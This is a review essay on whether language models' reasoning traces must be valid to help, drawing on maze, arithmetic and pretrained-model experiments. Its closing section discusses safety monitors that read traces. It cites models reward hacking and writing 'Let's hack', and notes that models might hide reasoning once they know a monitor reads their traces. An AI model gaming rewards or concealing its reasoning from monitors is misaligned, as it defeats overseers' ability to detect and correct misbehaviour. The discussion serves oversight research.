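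There is better evidence in pretrained models that irrelevant text can act as a prompt. Baherwani and colleagues found that the digits of pi and random numbers lowered Qwen3-235B's accuracy on multiplication when the prompt had no worked examples, but raised it when the prompt had ten. Lists of animals or fruits made another model, Qwen3.5-397B, stop using the short answer format, and its accuracy fell to almost zero. However, these effects depend on associations from earlier training, and the from-scratch maze models were trained only on mazes.

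### Is the baseline too weak?

The maze gap might arise more because the answer-only model did badly than because the swapped-trace model did well. This is an inference from the published scores, and it has a good deal of support.

After training on 50,000 Wilson mazes, the Qwen model solved 99.7% of such mazes with no trace, so a transformer can do the task without extra positions. However, Qwen is about 20 times larger and had already trained on text. Lehnert and colleagues' answer-only models, which also started from random weights, came close to their weakest correct-trace models when they had enough data. The Arizona State baseline rose from 3.3% in the preprint to 10.0% in the journal version with the same number of training mazes, which suggests it is sensitive to training details.

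Those details may not suit a model that writes only plans. Valmeekam and colleagues report one learning rate and a batch size of eight examples for all their from-scratch models, and they do not report tuning these settings separately for the answer-only model. Eight plans contain far fewer tokens than eight plans with traces, so the answer-only model has much less information to learn from in each update. Valmeekam and colleagues also report no answer-only model trained on Searchformer-style mazes, so it is unclear whether swapped traces work better than no traces on those mazes.

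A shortage of training tokens can't be the whole explanation. The iGSM answer-only model learned from one number per problem and still solved 87.6% of familiar problems. But it trained on about 51 million different problems, while the maze model trained on about 2 million examples (eight per step for 250,000 steps), or four passes through the same 500,000 mazes.

A known weakness of next-token training may also contribute. *On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning* cites Bachmann and Nagarajan's work on the "path-star" task, in which several paths lead out from one point and the model must write the path that ends at a given goal. Transformers often fail at this apparently simple task because they rely on shortcuts. During training, the model predicts each step with the correct earlier steps in its input. Once it has the first step, it can follow the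 path without knowing where the path leads, so only the first step trains it to plan.

Wilson mazes offer a similar shortcut. The generator connects a 15 by 15 lattice of cells through the single cells between them, and each connecting cell has one way in and one way out. About half the moves in any plan are therefore forced, and so are many of the others, because they run along corridors. A model could predict all of these moves from nearby walls and still be unable to predict which way to turn at a junction. At test time, one wrong turn can ruin the plan. If a route had three junctions and the model guessed between two options at each, it would get one maze in eight right.

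But the swapped-trace model trains on exactly the same plans, so it can use the same shortcut. The shortcut can explain why learning to plan is hard, but not why an irrelevant trace makes it easier. To make it easier, the trace would have to teach the network something it can use for planning. An A* log from any maze shows which cells are neighbours and how far each one is from a goal, so learning to write such logs might give the network an internal map of the grid that also helps it plan.

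Dualformer provides some support, since it did far better than an answer-only model even when it skipped its trace. But each of its training traces came from the maze being solved. On iGSM, a trace from another problem also contains well-formed, correct arithmetic, yet learning to write such traces did not help the model solve the problem it was given.

### Losing the thread in a long trace

A correct-trace model might do worse than a swapped-trace one because a mistake in its log can leave it in a state that did not appear in its training data. In many cases it then keeps writing until it reaches the 32,000-token limit. A swapped-trace model's log does not have to follow a particular maze, so the model can finish the log and write the plan. Valmeekam and colleagues report the errors and the runaway traces, but this explanation is an inference from their error tables.

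If this explanation is right, traces should be malformed more often on unfamiliar mazes, and they are. The correct-trace model trained on Wilson mazes wrote about 1,788 malformed traces across the five test sets. It solved 2,171 of the 3,000 mazes without loops, almost all of them after valid traces. Even if all the remaining traces on those mazes were malformed, at least 874 malformed traces must have come from the 2,000 mazes with loops. The malformed rate was therefore at least 44% on mazes with loops and at most 30% on the others.

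However, the other Wilson-trained model, the swapped-trace one, wrote a familiar trace and still solved only 11.7% of Drunkard's Walk mazes and 0.2% of Searchformer-style ones, so something other than a broken trace must have caused its failures. The pretrained results on Drunkard's Walk mazes also fit this explanation poorly. The correct-trace model solved 53.4% of them and the swapped-trace model solved 38.1%, even though only a third of the correct-trace model's correct plans followed a valid trace.

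The explanation best fits the results of training on Searchformer-style mazes. The correct-trace model trailed by 33 points even on the type of maze it was trained on, so unfamiliar mazes can't be the only cause of the gap. Open floor creates many ties between cells, which may make the log harder to keep track of. GRPO made malformed lines rarer and raised accuracy, as this explanation would predict, but it may also have changed how the model found its plans.

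None of this bears on the answer-only model, which has no trace in which to get lost.

### Traces that are easy to predict

Some traces are easier to learn from than others, and the most efficient algorithm doesn't necessarily produce the best ones. In the shortest-path study, researchers trained a three-layer transformer with 28.5 million parameters to find the shortest route through small networks of points. Without traces, the model failed to generalise to the larger networks even after training on about 340,000 examples. The researchers then compared traces from searches that explored the network in different orders.

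| Order of exploration | Average steps per trace | Accuracy with the same number of training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Layer by layer, with no wasted steps | 33 | Second |
| Random | 43 | Lowest |
| Depth first, with backtracking | 58 | Highest |

Depth-first traces worked best, even though they were longer, so about a third fewer training examples fit than with layer-by-layer traces. The researchers attribute this to predictability. Each step in a depth-first trace usually continues the one before it, while the next step in a random trace could be almost anywhere. The model trained on depth-first traces also gave higher probabilities to the tokens it wrote.

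Trace length was not the cause, because writing every step of the layer-by-layer trace twice made it longer than the depth-first trace but slightly lowered accuracy. Repeating steps at random lowered accuracy more. When the model trained on those traces always chose its most likely next token, it tended to get stuck in loops, averaging 231 steps per trace and finding the best route only 18% of the time. When it chose tokens at random according to their probabilities, its traces averaged 74 steps and it found the best route 81% of the time.

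Repeating the steps doubled the number of positions in the trace but brought no gain, which is also mild evidence against extra positions helping by themselves. However, the comparison held the number of training tokens fixed, so the model trained on doubled steps also saw fewer examples.

Kambhampati and colleagues similarly suggest that fully swapped data succeeds because of a "consistent pattern". But swapped traces are less predictable than correct ones in the sense that the shortest-path study measured. A correct trace begins at the maze's start cell, which the model can copy from the problem. A swapped trace can begin at any free cell of some other maze, so the model can do little better than pick at random among several hundred cells. It also can't infer the other maze's walls from the problem. If predictability decided the outcome, training on correct traces should have produced better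 results than training on swapped ones.

Swapped traces might still be easier to learn in a different sense, because a model has nothing more to learn from them once it can write a plausible log. After that, it can only get better at predicting the plan. A model trained on correct traces has to keep improving its log, because each detail depends on the maze. Plotting how quickly the two models' errors on trace tokens level off would test this, but Valmeekam and colleagues do not report those curves. The shortest-path study used only traces that belonged to the right problem, so it gives no direct evidence about unrelated ones.

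### When one pass is not enough

To explain the difference between mazes and arithmetic, Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the content of a trace starts to matter when a problem needs more serial computation than a single forward pass can provide. An unfamiliar maze has a new layout on a grid of the same size, whereas a harder iGSM problem needs more operations, many of which depend on earlier results.

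A late layer's result can get back to an early layer only through written tokens. In a correct iGSM trace, the model writes that a quantity is 21, and the next pass can start from 21. A swapped trace contains no such result. Its irrelevant tokens can add parallel computation, but the longest chain of dependent steps between the problem and the start of the answer is still about one pass through the layers.

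The upper bound that Brown-Cohen and colleagues derived for the smallest Gemma 3 model they examined is

```
depth = 4370 + 8 · log₂ T
```

where T is the length of the input in tokens. The logarithm comes from adding up information across positions, since a network can add T numbers in pairs, then add the pairs, and so on. A swapped trace that made a maze problem four times as long would raise the bound by 16 steps, from about 4,454 to 4,470.

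If this explanation is right, the answer-only and swapped-trace models should fail at roughly the same difficulty, while correct-trace models should keep solving harder problems. The iGSM scores fit this prediction well.

| Operations | Answer-only | Swapped-trace | Correct-trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 98.2% | 96.5% | 100.0% |
| 7 | 94.4% | 82.3% | 100.0% |
| 9 | 72.9% | 56.7% | 100.0% |
| 11 | 48.9% | 29.7% | 100.0% |
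| 13 | 20.9% | 18.7% | 100.0% |

The theory doesn't predict where a model will fail, however. Bounds in the thousands do little to explain why a model struggles with nine operations. They count elementary steps, such as adding two numbers inside the network, and a trained model may not use all of them. The iGSM models may also have failed to learn a method that their layers could carry out.

Counting layers is more practical. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, Redwood Research, 2026) proposes a related measure of how much serial work a model can do without writing anything readable. Across models with published weights, this measure closely follows the number of layers, with some exceptions. If depth is the limit in iGSM, swapped-trace models with more layers should handle more operations. More layers did raise accuracy on a simplified version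 of iGSM, but those models had not trained on swapped traces.

The same reasoning rules out a lack of serial depth as the explanation for the maze gap. The swapped-trace model solved 83.3% of Wilson mazes although its traces contained no information about them. Finding those plans therefore can't have required more serial depth than a pass through the layers provides, plus whatever the model worked out while writing the plan. The answer-only model has the same layers and writes the same kind of plan, so its 10.0% solve rate must have another cause. The most likely candidates are too few positions for parallel work and poor training.

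The explanation also implies that swapped traces should stop working on large enough mazes. Valmeekam and colleagues did not test this, since all their mazes were 30 by 30 and they varied difficulty only for a correct-trace model. In their early Sokoban test, which used longer solutions than the training average, the correct-trace model solved even fewer puzzles than the swapped-trace model, so that test does not support the prediction.

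### The missing control runs

Neither the maze study nor the iGSM study reports a model trained on filler, which would most directly test whether the content of a swapped trace matters at all. The table lists this and other runs that would help distinguish between the explanations.

| Missing run | What the result would show |
|---|---|
| Train a maze model on dots, matched in length to the swapped traces | High accuracy would mean that extra positions are enough. Low accuracy would mean that A* logs help even when they come from the wrong maze. |
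| Train an answer-only model on Searchformer-style mazes, and tune its settings separately | High accuracy would mean that much of the benefit of swapped traces comes from a weak baseline. |
| Give the swapped-trace model the same trace for every maze | Unchanged accuracy would mean that the model doesn't adapt its trace to the problem. |
| Block the trace positions from drawing on the maze | A large fall in accuracy would mean that the model computes something about the maze at those positions. |
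| Give the correct-trace model a true A* log at test time | High accuracy would mean that its failures come from writing the log and not from reading the plan out of it. |
| Train swapped-trace models with more layers, and test them on larger mazes | Accuracy that falls as mazes grow but recovers with more layers would support the serial-computation account. |

Making the swapped-trace model skip its trace at test time would also be informative, but a low score would be hard to interpret because its training examples never put the plan straight after the maze. Dualformer's training avoids this problem by removing the whole trace from 5% of examples. Doing the same with swapped traces would show how much of the benefit comes from training on them and how much from generating them at test time.

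## What small models trained from scratch can show about large ones

The maze models are small and were trained only on mazes. Researchers disagree about how much the maze models' behaviour reveals about large reasoning models, which first learn from vast amounts of human writing and are then trained to write long traces.

### The case for small models

Valmeekam and colleagues chose small models because they consider the question nearly impossible to settle on large ones. DeepSeek's R1 can write dozens of pages of ambiguous text in response to a simple query, and outside researchers can't inspect its training data. Kambhampati and colleagues add that readers tend to spot familiar phrases in such a trace and assume the rest is sound. When researchers train a small model on mazes, they choose every training example and can use a program to check every line of the model's traces.

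The maze group compares its models to the "model organisms" of biology, simple species that scientists study to learn about more complicated ones. A model that starts from random weights also has no earlier training on maze problems, while Qwen3-8B, which the group also tested, may have had some.

The case also rests on a point of logic. Many people assume something like this:

```
for every model and task:   trace raises accuracy  →  trace is meaningful
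```

A small model can disprove a claim about all models if it is an exception. The swapped-trace model appears to be an exception to the claim that traces must be valid to help, since it far outperformed the answer-only model on Wilson mazes without ever writing a valid trace. Valmeekam and colleagues likewise accept that traces can have a meaning people can interpret, but deny that they must.

### What one counterexample refutes

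The swapped traces clearly have nothing to do with their mazes, so if they help the model, they are a counterexample to the claim that a trace must be meaningful to help. The evidence that they help comes from a comparison with an answer-only model, which may be too weak a baseline. If a better-tuned answer-only model did as well as the swapped-trace model, the swapped traces would no longer be a counterexample.

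The arithmetic experiments of Puduppully and colleagues provide a stronger counterexample to a weaker claim, that a trace must be valid to help. Their model trained on traces with 30% of the sentences scrambled easily beat the answer-only model on problems with 15 operations, although none of its traces was valid. The remaining sentences in its training traces were still a correct derivation for the right problem, so the result leaves open whether a helpful trace has to be relevant.

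Valmeekam and colleagues test a strict version of the claim that traces are meaningful, which requires every correct answer to follow a valid trace and every valid trace to lead to a correct answer. Few people who defend reading traces hold this version. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known case for reading traces to keep AI systems safe, and it describes traces as incomplete representations of a model's reasoning. A counterexample to the strict version doesn't refute a claim about what traces usually reveal.

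The small models don't provide a stable rate of valid traces that could be applied to R1. Among correct answers to familiar problems, the share with valid traces was about 98% for the Wilson-trained maze model and 43% for the Searchformer-style model after reinforcement learning. In arithmetic, it fell from 99.5% to 68.4% as the problems got harder. A rate that varies this much between models of similar design is weak evidence about R1.

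### Words that already have meanings

A maze model learns how to use "create" and "close" from its maze data alone, whereas a pretrained model has already learned how people use words. Korbak and colleagues argue that this gives the pretrained model a "natural language prior", a tendency to use the words in its trace much as people would.

If this prior matters, irrelevant traces should be less useful to pretrained models than to maze models, and so far they have been. Swapped traces gave Qwen3-8B no clear advantage over training on answers alone. When Li and colleagues replaced all the steps in maths traces with steps from other problems, their model did worse than when they deleted the steps. The two closest tests on pretrained models have therefore not reproduced the most surprising maze result. Both tests used fine-tuning on fairly small datasets, so they don't show what would happen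 if irrelevant traces were used on a much larger scale.

Pretrained models performed much better after training on traces with random digits or wrong answers than after training on traces with irrelevant steps, so the prior from pretraining seems to favour relevant steps more than correct ones.

Kambhampati and colleagues suggest instead that large models' traces read so naturally because the models imitate "cultural routines" in human writing. A model might write "let me check that" because people write it at similar points, whether or not any checking follows. This is a good reason not to judge a trace by its tone, but it doesn't explain why pretrained models gain so little from irrelevant steps, which can have the same tone.

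### Where reinforcement learning starts

A large model usually writes readable text, much of it sound, before reinforcement learning begins. The maze runs suggest that this starting point affects whether the steps stay sound. After GRPO, nearly all of the Wilson-trained model's correct plans still came after valid traces. This was true of fewer than half of the correct plans from the Searchformer-style model, which had started with more invalid traces. A large model that gets most of its right answers through sound steps might keep using such steps, as the Wilson-trained model did.

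The Searchformer-style run is also a reason for caution, because the share of mazes solved with a valid trace rose before it fell, and a shorter experiment would have missed the decline. Korbak and colleagues warn that traces could drift from readable language if developers put much more computing power into outcome-based training, because such training does not reward legibility.

A large model, DeepSeek's R1-Zero, shows some evidence of drift. DeepSeek trained this forerunner of R1 with reinforcement learning alone, and its traces mixed English and Chinese. According to Kambhampati and colleagues, DeepSeek then retrained the model on curated English traces, which lowered its accuracy without any measured gain in validity. Mixing two languages is a mild kind of drift, since a bilingual reader can still follow the text. The maze models can't show whether a stranger kind would develop, because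 their vocabulary has only 944 tokens and nearly all their training traces follow one rigid format.

### Problems that need more steps

Korbak and colleagues argue that a transformer has to use its trace as working memory on any task that needs a long enough series of dependent steps. On such a task, the trace must contain information that the model uses.

The two sets of small models differ as this argument predicts. After training on swapped traces, the maze models could solve most familiar mazes, but the arithmetic models could not solve long problems. The maze results are therefore a poor guide to tasks long enough to require written steps, such as a difficult proof or a large programming job.

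Puduppully and colleagues accept that their results fit this view, but point out that a necessary trace can still be wrong. It can also be unreadable, like the scrambled blocks that held values for later sentences in some of their arithmetic traces. Korbak and colleagues allow for this possibility. They argue that some of the information must be in the trace, and rely on the natural language prior for the further claim that people can understand it.

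### The exchange in *Quanta Magazine*

In July 2026, Quanta Magazine brought the maze results to a wider audience with *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, an essay by a science journalist. It reports that replacing a model's correct traces with irrelevant ones did not harm its performance. The researchers made this change in the model's training data, though readers could think they edited a finished model's output.

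In an essay summing up the evidence, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute wrote that producing traces improves accuracy, that the text isn't necessarily faithful to what happens inside the model, and that much of it can be removed without loss. For the last point, she cites a 2025 study of large open reasoning models by researchers at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley. In that study, between 30% and 60% of the steps had minimal effect on the models' answers to maths questions, and cutting half of the steps barely reduced accuracy. This is more direct evidence about large models than any maze experiment. It also implies that at least 40% of the steps had more than a minimal effect, which one wouldn't expect if the traces were as irrelevant as swapped ones.

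William Merrill, who co-authored the 2024 experiment with rows of dots, said that nothing guarantees a trace has to be meaningful. This is a claim about what is possible, which small models are well suited to establishing. Pavel Izmailov, of New York University and Anthropic, doubted that reinforcement learning gives models an incentive to write faithful traces, which is a claim about what is likely. The maze runs support his doubt only indirectly, because they measured whether traces were valid, not whether they were faithful.

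Subbarao Kambhampati, who leads the Arizona State group, hypothesized that a large model performs "approximate retrieval" from its training data, and that the tokens in a trace help bring up useful material, much as mumbling can jog a person's memory. If so, the exact words would matter little, though related ones might help. He also argued that it would be much harder for a language model to describe its reasoning step by step before giving a solution than to guess the solution.

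The arithmetic results count against that last argument, at least for derivations. At 15 operations, the model that wrote out its steps was right four times as often as the one that went straight to the answer. Writing the steps can be how a model does the calculation, rather than a description of one it has already done internally. The retrieval hypothesis is harder to test because it allows related words to help and unrelated ones to be harmless, which fits both the maze results and most of the results that differ from them.

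Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI was scornful of "these 'scientific' papers from last summer", but the essay reports him disputing only Apple's results. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Apple researchers reported that the accuracy of large reasoning models collapsed on puzzles beyond a certain complexity. Bubeck called these results wrong, blamed a training quirk in models that are now obsolete, and said that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem.

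His objection doesn't apply to the maze experiments. Apple tested how well finished commercial models solved puzzles, and a newer model can overturn that kind of result by solving them. The maze group trained its own models to find out whether traces have to be correct, so quirks in a commercial model's training could not have affected the results, and a better commercial model would not change them.

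Bubeck also said that OpenAI's model reasons as a person would, and that anyone could look at the trace behind its solution to the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics. The essay notes that OpenAI had released a rewritten summary, which two experts produced with the help of another OpenAI model. Google DeepMind and Anthropic also keep their models' raw traces private. A summary can help mathematicians follow a proof, but nobody can use it to check whether the original trace was valid.

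Kambhampati didn't dispute that the model had solved the problem, and all the researchers in the essay agreed that reasoning models can produce significant and accurate results. They also acknowledged that negative findings, especially from smaller open models, may not apply to the newest systems. They disagree mainly about why the systems work, and the private traces are part of the evidence that could settle the question.

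### Should safety monitors rely on traces?

Some developers use a second AI system to read a model's trace and flag signs of harmful intent. Valmeekam and colleagues think it unwise to rely on this in safety-critical settings. They argue that a trace can improve performance without meaning what it appears to mean. They also argue that no theory connects the meaning of a trace to the answer, beyond the fact that earlier tokens change the probabilities of later ones. They consider the evidence that traces correspond to internal computation circumstantial. For the same reason, they question alarming conclusions about deception researchers have drawn from traces. They would rather have a third party verify the model's solutions and decisions.

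Kambhampati and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Palod and colleagues in which people saw answers they couldn't check. Seeing the trace or a summary of it made people trust the answer more, whether or not it was right, so they accepted more wrong answers than people who saw only the answer. This is a strong argument against showing users traces as proof of quality, but a weaker one against monitoring traces, where the reader is looking for reasons to distrust the model.

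Korbak and colleagues respond to the general worry about traces by arguing that an incomplete trace can still be useful as one layer of protection among several. They cite cases in which models exploiting flaws in their reward functions wrote phrases such as "Let's hack". This kind of monitoring needs some correlation between what a model writes and what it does, but the correlation doesn't have to be close to perfect.

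Suppose a model misbehaves in 100 of 100,000 tasks, and its trace contains something suspicious in 40% of those cases and in 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Misbehaviour | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 999 | 1,039 |
| Not flagged | 60 | 98,901 | 98,961 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Reviewing the 1,039 flagged tasks would uncover 40 cases of misbehaviour, while reviewing the same number at random would uncover about one. The monitor is very useful even though it misses most of the misbehaviour. A clean trace is weak evidence of safety, because it lowers the chance of misbehaviour only from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,650.

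A monitor would be useless if large models' traces were like those of the swapped-trace model, because their content would be unrelated to the task and suspicious phrases would appear equally often in harmful and harmless cases. The examples that Korbak and colleagues cite suggest that large models' traces are not like this, at least when a model has no incentive to hide anything. Trace validity, the measure used in the maze and arithmetic studies, is also much stricter than monitoring requires. One bad line among 300 makes an A* log invalid, whereas a plan to steal a password would still be visible in a trace that contained an arithmetic slip. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) therefore proposes measuring legibility and coverage instead.

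Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a monitor might work. A task may be too long for a model to do without writing out its reasoning, or the model may tend to write it out even when it doesn't have to. They say it is unclear how much of the success so far depends on each. The arithmetic results from small models support the first reason. The maze results call for caution about the second, because they show that a model can learn to write fluent traces that have no bearing on its answers. Korbak and colleagues also expect the tendency to be fragile, because a model might override it when given information that a monitor is reading its trace.

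Models are easier to monitor when they need to write out their reasoning, but they may need to do so less as they improve. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI found that models reason better without a trace when pretraining has made them better at predicting text, and that some architecture changes also improve reasoning without a trace. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

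The maze group recommends verifying solutions, which avoids these problems when verification is possible. A program can check a path through a maze instantly. Checking everything an AI agent did during a week of programming is much harder, and the finished product may look fine even if the agent did something harmful. Developers can both verify solutions and monitor traces, and Korbak and colleagues recommend monitoring alongside existing safety methods. The disagreement is about how much to rely on a trace when no one can verify the outcome.

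Puduppully and colleagues draw a narrower conclusion than the maze group, although the two groups overlap. They argue that a trace has to be valid before anyone can take it at face value as a derivation, and that validity can decline on harder problems even when all the training traces were correct and the model had no incentive to conceal anything. A developer who finds that traces are reliable on familiar tasks therefore can't assume the same for harder ones. They don't dispute that monitoring can be useful when traces are imperfect. They call direct extrapolation from their small models to frontier systems "unwarranted", and say that researchers must test frontier systems directly.
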